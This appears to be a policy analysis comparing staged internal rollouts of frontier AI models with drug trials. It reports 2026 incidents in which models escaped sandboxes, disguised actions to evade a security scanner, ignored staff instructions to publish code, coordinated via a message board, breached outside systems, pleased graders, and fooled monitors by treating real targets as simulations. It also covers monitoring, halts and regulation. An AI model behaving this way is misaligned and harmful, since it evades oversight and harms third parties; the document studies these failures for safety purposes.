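In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to decide whether to stop work after monitoring turned up something worrying. Between them they halted staff access to one model, several kinds of evaluation and parts of their training, and later restarted most of this work. In a drug trial, the protocol would have specified in advance what should trigger each halt, whereas people at the two companies mostly had to work it out at the time.

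### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

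Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox. In one case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past the scanner and told the user about it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so software that checked one action at a time could miss what the steps were leading to.

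In another case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions ask for a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published its method.

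OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A pause could not make the method private again. Little was lost in this case, but a pause also could not have made a customer's data private again if the model had published it.

After these and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use. It turned the failures into new tests and built the monitor that reviews whole sessions. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better.

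OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay was a sensible but fairly weak check. The model behaves somewhat differently each time, so it may not have tried the same thing again, and catching known failures is little evidence of catching new ones. The "low-severity" label also seems too mild. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into machines that other employees were using. In another, it issued a command to kill every program it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it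 timed out. Neither did much damage, but this kind of persistence was the reason for the pause.

The OpenAI case is still the best published example of limited internal use working as a sentinel should. The model showed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI stopped before giving it to more people. With Mythos Preview, the worst behaviour appeared after Anthropic's 24-hour window had ended.

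OpenAI did not disclose how many people had access, how long it took to pause after the first sign of trouble, or whether it had set any threshold in advance, so it is hard to judge how much the limit on access achieved. The limit protected the company far more if ten people had the model than if half the research staff did. The public post happened during an evaluation, so at least one of the main examples didn't come from employees' everyday work.

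The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that many people in AI safety praised OpenAI for pausing a valuable system and publishing the details. The policy analyst Nathan Calvin was glad of OpenAI's account but thought its tone was too calm, given that the model had posted confidential code in public. His criticism seems fair, because the model got out of its sandbox before anyone paused it, yet OpenAI presents the episode as gradual deployment working as it should.

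### Harm during evaluations

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI's security staff were discovering that other OpenAI models had probably broken into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Staff had switched off some safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st.

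Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found when it searched its own records in response to the news. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

The earliest of the three break-ins dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. About six months therefore passed between the first known break-in and the first halt. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything either. No stopping rule could have helped until someone noticed the break-ins.

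The third set of incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of those runs, the institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

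Giving staff access in stages would not have caught any of these incidents, because none began with an employee using a new model for ordinary work. A company also cannot move such evaluations to a later stage, because it needs the results to decide whether anyone should have the model.

### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI had interrupted the hacking evaluations once already, two weeks before it discovered the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report together give the sequence:

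| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking evaluations; on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the store; staff take it offline and find that someone has gained administrator control |
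| 5–6 July | Staff rebuild the store and block the known route |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's systems |

The restart failed within about a day. Staff had repaired the store and closed the hole they knew about, but had not worked out why agents kept looking for holes. The leaders handling the outage did not realize that agents were communicating with one another, although other employees had seen this in May and June. Evidently nothing required those employees to tell the leaders, or the leaders to ask.

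The decision of 27 June resembles the one at Biotrial on the morning of the sixth dose, when the staff on duty had no procedure for the situation and carried on with the schedule. The June decision was easier to get wrong than it looks in hindsight, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test may simply be doing the exercise. But the responders had already found that agents were leaving messages for one another and using the store to reach other parts of the network. A simple rule would have been to pause any evaluation in which agents get past their restrictions until a named person has explained how and why. Under that rule, the evaluation would have stopped two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

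### What OpenAI halted afterwards

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the wider halts. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the runs one workload at a time. Some resumed under tighter controls, and others had to wait for further changes.

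OpenAI kept the evaluation that had caused the trouble switched off and did not automatically restart even the less risky hacking evaluations. It also shut down the research model responsible and related models. By 23 July staff reported that all work with that family of models had ended, but on 29 July they found another snapshot still in light use. A large AI company apparently has to search for every copy of a model, whereas a clinic knows exactly who has had its drug. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt runs by type of agent or task.

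OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. During the pause, the company strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, while staff ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards, a bit like going back to a lower dose in a drug trial. OpenAI wants more evidence of alignment before it starts the large run, but doesn't say how much would be enough.

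In a separate pause, OpenAI stopped many training and research jobs involving Astra, then an unreleased model, after determining on 7 August that it might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The jobs were halted until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed this pause earlier in the month.

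OpenAI also now uses software to monitor training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected under a new rule to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue.

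The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI concluded that such monitoring would have been well worth having earlier, because its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had been running such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

### What Anthropic halted

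Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the changes required before the evaluations resumed. For tests inside the company, Anthropic built software that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent test records for escapes and moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

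Outside testers had to accept a list of practices before they could resume work on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should tell the model plainly what it may and may not touch, and use a monitor that can end a run. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that can't finish a task tend to look for a way around it. OpenAI found the same pattern. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

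These conditions dealt mainly with the test environment. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. In September it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also said that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

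By then Anthropic had resumed the evaluations with models that would probably still misbehave if the containment failed. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Restarting may be reasonable, since companies need to test dangerous models somewhere, but its safety depends largely on the sandbox and the monitor.

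For several weeks, Anthropic also halted its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice tasks and scoring systems it uses in training. Most came back with new monitoring software. Some had to wait for human review, and others for a better version of the software. This is the most gradual restart either company has described.

Anthropic already had experience with pauses and restarts. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work properly, and they discarded three days of its training. In April, new training environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, so the company froze changes to environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and each repaired one needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

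An Anthropic experiment supports this caution. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. But certification depends on people taking the warnings seriously, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

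In the spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping development despite these measures.

In October, Anthropic announced another halt. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and running commands on a server through a basic flaw. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company judged the harm minimal. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal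 Tests* (2026).

The access stays off until Anthropic has verified its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The summary also reports that the main cases came from harmless tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. In July, Anthropic halted only hacking evaluations, because it had found the harm there. The October halt covers all internal evaluations, although some of the unintended actions also occurred in internal use.

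### Which halts followed a rule

| Halt | Trigger set beforehand | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the long-horizon model | None disclosed | New safeguards, tested by replaying past failures |
| OpenAI: hacking evaluations, 5–7 July | None disclosed | Known route blocked |
| OpenAI: research runs, from July | None disclosed | Review of each workload under new controls |
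| OpenAI: Astra work, August | A capability threshold | Move to systems that meet a new security standard |
| OpenAI: largest training run | None disclosed | More evidence of alignment, amount unspecified |
| Anthropic: hacking evaluations, 23 July | None disclosed | Blocking software and stronger sandboxes; new practices for outside testers |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | None disclosed | New monitoring or a manual review |
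| Anthropic: live internet in evaluations, October | None disclosed | Verified security and monitoring |

Only the Astra halt clearly followed from a threshold written down in advance, and OpenAI was still working out the security standard that the paused work had to meet. The other halts seem to have been decisions made on the day, although either company may have unpublished internal rules.

Deciding on the day whether to stop can still be quick. The UK institute ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, after finding that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public project. Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the break-ins only the next day. But Anthropic was looking for such signs because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident. OpenAI's staff had no such example on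 27 June, and busy people can easily explain away an agent that probes a network during a hacking test. A rule fixed in advance is most useful in that situation.

The companies were more careful about restarting than about stopping. After the July incidents, they generally named something that had to change before work could restart, and often resumed it in parts. But each company set its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them, whereas a drug company needs approval for any restart that its protocol didn't provide for.

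OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closest to a stopping rule in the medical sense. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting something, so a pause could take about an hour from detection. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. For Astra, the monitoring also covers every use of the model with tools, so it would apply to employees' agents as well as to tests.

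The rule depends on the alerts catching problems. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the summer's incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the real internet, which the model was attacking, as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking software reliably caught such behaviour, though. OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down severe cases automatically, and is working on a way to end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond in time.

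## What laws and company policies require before internal use

The law mostly let OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to halt work in the summer of 2026 and when to restart it. California and New York have the most explicit laws on internal use. Neither state requires a company to start with a small group of staff, wait before adding more, or write a stopping rule. European Union law may impose heavier duties, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies to internal use.

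### California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duties on internal use fall mainly on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company that gives a new model only to its own staff has therefore not deployed it, and does not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires at release. It does have three other duties:

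- It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
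- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These duties cover only very serious harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers usually have to report an incident only if someone has been hurt or such a catastrophe has happened. Even without harm, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the misbehaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 probably did not meet these conditions.

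The quarterly summary can also arrive late. A company might file a summary the day before its staff get a new model. If it announces the model six weeks later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public will hear about the model before the next summary is due.

Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A trial with ten engineers would probably not count as extensive use, so the company would have to review the risks before widening access. On this reading, the law fits a staged rollout quite well, but a company could also do one review and then give the model to everybody.

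New York's law is very similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to get the state's agreement for any reporting schedule other than every three months.

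New York also bars a large developer from developing or operating one of these models in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest either state comes to requiring permission before internal use. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years rather than for each model. The state office that receives the statement can demand more information, so it could in principle ask for a rollout plan.

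Both states require a company to follow its own published framework, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that wrote a waiting period into its framework would therefore be legally required to wait. Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving out such a promise. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

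California lawmakers weakened their bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the changes included making the assessments of internal use confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company large enough to have these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI product on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal use. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing them on the market, but under recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A coding agent connected to the company's servers would be such a system. In *You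 Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt from the Act.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a company that uses a model every day to speed up its commercial work, though they describe the exemptions' boundaries as untested.

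Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also update their assessment if new tools or more computing power materially change what a model can do. This last requirement is more useful for a staged rollout than the American rules, because giving agents new permissions could trigger a fresh assessment. But the company judges whether a change is material, and many small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

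The Code also requires a detailed report on each model placed on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as in their reading of recital 97, the Code would seem to require the detailed report for those models too.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The fine matters more for internal use, because a sales ban would not affect a model that the company never planned to sell.

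Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models can't break out of.

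Some lawyers argue that the research exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the incidents, because they happened during testing. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the case who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The exemption seems a stronger defence for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

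The outcome will affect other companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its July break-in, but may not require companies to report future ones.

A hacking exercise is easier to describe as testing than ordinary staff work is. A staged rollout would blur this distinction because the first group does real work partly to find out how the model behaves. A company could argue that this group are testers and that its own duties begin only when everyone else gets the model.

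### The companies' own frameworks

The leading companies' frameworks do address internal risks. Delaney and colleagues cite three of them:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a capability threshold for models with opportunities for "high-stakes sabotage".
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.
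- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that hold up against malicious insiders and misaligned models.

These passages cover which dangers to guard against and how strong the safeguards should be. A company with those safeguards in place could follow them and still give a model to all its staff on the same day.

The closest things to a waiting period and a stopping rule are Anthropic's 24-hour window and OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which the companies announced in a system card and an online post. SB 53 does not clearly require a company to keep a promise it makes only in such a document. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

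### How approval of a drug trial differs

A regulator and an ethics committee must approve a drug company's trial plan before anyone receives the first dose. None of the AI rules described here requires a company to get outside approval before using a model internally.

| | Before first use | During use | Small first group, wait and stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published framework | Risk summaries, usually quarterly; incident reports within 15 days | No |
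| New York, from January 2027 | Published framework and a statement about the company | Risk summaries, usually quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| EU, as Kwon and Casper and Delaney and colleagues describe it | General safety framework | New assessment after material changes; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | None described |
| European first-in-human trial | Approval of the whole plan | Safety review before each new cohort; approval of substantial changes | Yes, with exceptions to the sentinel if justified |

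Approval does not guarantee that a plan is safe. Regulators and ethics committees approved the TGN1412 trial, which dosed volunteers at ten-minute intervals, and the Rennes trial, which had weak stopping rules. An AI regulator with no agreed standard for a safe rollout could easily approve a bad plan too.

Approval makes a plan harder to relax. A drug company needs permission to shorten its safety review, but an AI company in California can shorten a waiting period it set for itself and explain the change up to 30 days later.

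### Proposals for internal use

Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. They also expect companies to keep their best models internal, because a company that automates its own research first could pull further ahead of its rivals. They therefore want companies to test for hidden goals before internal use, and to write a system card then rather than at release. Cleared staff and relevant government agencies would receive the card.

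They also propose that each company have a board to supervise decisions about internal deployment and a team to enforce those decisions through monitoring and human review. The board could decide when the next group of staff gets a model, much as a safety review group decides whether a drug trial can go on to the next cohort. The board's independence would be a problem because its members would work for a company that wants to use the model.

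Kwon and Casper focus on when legal duties should begin. They suggest basing this on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems, regardless of whether the company calls this research. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 shows why the definition matters. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without meeting the bill's requirements could not stop internal use.

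Their alternative is a limit on the total computing power a model can use before the duties apply. Regulators could check this more easily, although it might not track risk very well. It is the closest of these ideas to a maximum dose, because it would cap how much work a model could do before anyone had to assess it. However, a company could still use up the whole allowance in a day by giving the model to everyone in the company.

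Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose that companies write a risk report for each internal model that is riskier than their public ones. In the report, the company would argue that the model lacks the ability, inclination or opportunity to do serious harm, and would include the strongest counterarguments. If a new model substantially undermines the argument in the previous report, the company would have 14 days to submit a new report. It would also report quarterly to catch gradual changes.

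Fourteen days may be reasonable for a report this detailed, but it is slow for controlling a rollout. If a company gave everyone a model after a 24-hour check, the regulator might not see the safety argument until nearly two weeks later. Delaney and colleagues also wouldn't ask for a new report when a company adds a single tool. That may be too lenient for a staged rollout, because one tool can greatly expand what agents can do.

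*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that companies should disclose, including roughly how many employees have access, how long agents work without human direction, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour. If companies gave this information by date, outsiders could see whether a rollout had been gradual and whether the company had planned its response in advance.

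### Objections to regulating internal use

Kwon and Casper acknowledge that rules on internal use could burden ordinary research. Staff often use a model and improve it at the same time, so a strict rule could restrict harmless experiments, while a loose one would be easy to evade. Regulators would also need experts who can understand what the companies show them.

Disclosure also carries risks. Details of internal use could reveal a company's research methods, and details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals might speed up too if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards its own research. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear power and medicine already have ways to share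 confidential information with regulators.

These objections are stronger against detailed public disclosure than against a rule on staging. A law could require a small first group, a waiting period and a written stopping rule, while letting the company choose the numbers and submit them confidentially. The law would still need a workable definition of a new model, because companies update internal models continually and can't restart a rollout for every snapshot.

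### Outside assessors

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine their internal models by agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

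The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves or withdraw without anyone being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement.

The companies have since given assessors longer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, although it could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its risk report. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,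 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such assessors could check whether a company kept to its own waiting period and stopping rules, which outsiders can't do from a system card. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to give anyone this kind of access.

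## Where the comparison holds, where it fails, and a worked rollout plan

No law requires an AI company to stage a new model's rollout to its own staff, so a company that wants to do this has to write its own plan. It can take much of the structure from drug trials, but it needs to change some parts because AI models and drugs harm different people in different ways.

| | First-in-human trial | Internal rollout |
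|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The volunteer, who agreed to the risk | Colleagues, shared systems and outsiders |
| What counts as a dose | The amount of the drug | Users, permissions, length of unsupervised runs, access to sensitive systems |
| How fast harm shows | Within hours in London, on the fifth day in Rennes | Anything from seconds to months, often depending on how much work the model does |
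| Whether exposure is reversible | The drug leaves the body at its own pace | Access can end quickly, but the model's past actions remain |
| Who may stop | The volunteer, the doctors, the sponsor or the regulator | Mostly the company |

### Who is harmed

In London and Rennes, the drug harmed only people who took it, so the clinics could have limited the number harmed by dosing fewer people. An AI company can't rely on this, because a model can also affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

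A small first group still reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong. Ten employees using a model create about a hundredth as many chances as 1,000 would, if each gives it about as much work. But one agent can sometimes do as much damage as many, for example by deleting a shared database or publishing customers' records. Waiting after that agent's session before starting the next wouldn't prevent the damage, just as no interval between infusions could have protected the first man in London. He needed a lower dose, and the nearest equivalent for a company is to give the first agents fewer permissions.

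### What counts as a dose

The number of users is the easiest part of the dose to count, but it can be misleading. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used the most computation used over ten times as much as the median researcher, so two groups of ten people could have very different exposure. Agent hours at each level of permission would be a better measure. An internal system may also be able to start training runs and call on other AI systems, as Kwon and Casper point out, and an agent with those permissions can raise its own dose.

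Dose-escalation designs assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. This is only partly true of permissions. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was most likely to try to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed. It sometimes tried to start a job with looser permissions when its sandbox was too restrictive, and sometimes searched for a Slack or GitHub login when it didn't have one. Tight permissions may therefore lead to more attempts, each of which can do less damage. A drop in attempts after the company loosens permissions doesn't show that the next stage is safer.

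### Speed, reversal and the power to stop

A drug trial has to wait for a volunteer's body to react, but a company can run hundreds of agent sessions at once and see in a day what one employee might not see in a year. A waiting period for a model should therefore require a minimum amount of work as well as a minimum number of days. The days matter because some tasks take that long and people need time to notice problems. If an agent writes a subtle flaw into security code, for example, staff may not find it for months.

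In principle, a company can withdraw a model from everyone at once, but someone has to decide to do it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is a sensible response to such delays.

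Withdrawing a model also leaves its work in place, including code it wrote and data it produced for training later models. A company could label everything a new model produces during the rollout, so that staff can find it and remove it if necessary.

A trial volunteer can leave at any time, but an employee whose files an agent is changing may not know the agent exists. It would make sense to let any employee pause the new model, whether or not they use it, and to give outsiders an address for reporting urgent problems.

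### Copies of one model and patients who differ

A drug that is safe for five volunteers may harm a sixth because their bodies differ, but employees using a new model are all using copies of the same system. This makes a single failure more informative, because every copy probably has the same weakness, and one repair can protect everyone. But a situation that makes one copy misbehave may also affect thousands of others on the same day.

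Copies still don't do the same thing every time. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 took no such action against outsiders in 34 of the 43 runs. If each run had the same independent chance, one run would have missed the problem 79% of the time, and six runs would have missed it 24% of the time:

(34 ÷ 43)⁶ ≈ 0.24

Whether a model misbehaves depends as much on its task and surroundings as on chance. Anthropic found much lower rates of misbehaviour in ordinary internal use than AISI found in an exercise that gave agents hacking tasks and internet access. A company should therefore choose a first group whose members do different kinds of work. A recruiter, a lawyer and someone who maintains servers would probably reveal more than ten engineers from one team.

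A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, whereas Kwon and Casper describe internal AI systems as changing continuously, without natural checkpoints. If the first group tests one snapshot and everyone else gets a later one, the company has not really tested the snapshot it is releasing. It can create checkpoints by choosing one snapshot for general use and limiting newer ones to researchers, under tight permissions, until the next rollout.

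### When a model recognises a trial

An AI model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Drug trials differ in this respect because a volunteer's liver works the same way in a clinic as elsewhere, even though the volunteer may behave differently there.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some have weakened faster than they expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning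 that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 scored high on evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means a judge connected the awareness to something the model chose to do. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

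Other experiments give conflicting answers:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.
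- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. The right objective and a wrong one moved them in opposite directions.
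- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the AISI exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

A company can't correct its test results by a fixed amount, because the bias may run in either direction. Fable 5.2 looked better when it had been told about the test, while Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that excuses itself this way in a test could do the same on real tasks.

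Evaluation awareness is one of the better reasons for a staged rollout. The first group gives the model real work on real systems, so it has fewer artificial details to notice. But a model might still recognise the early stages if they had special instructions or unusually heavy monitoring. The company should keep the instructions and monitoring the same throughout the rollout and after it ends. Otherwise a model could pass every review and misbehave only once the monitoring became lighter.

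### Logs, replays and hidden reasoning

The best reply to these objections is that a company can record nearly everything an agent does and search the records later, whereas a clinic can't re-examine every hour of a volunteer's metabolism. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched 481 million records after the summer's break-ins. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

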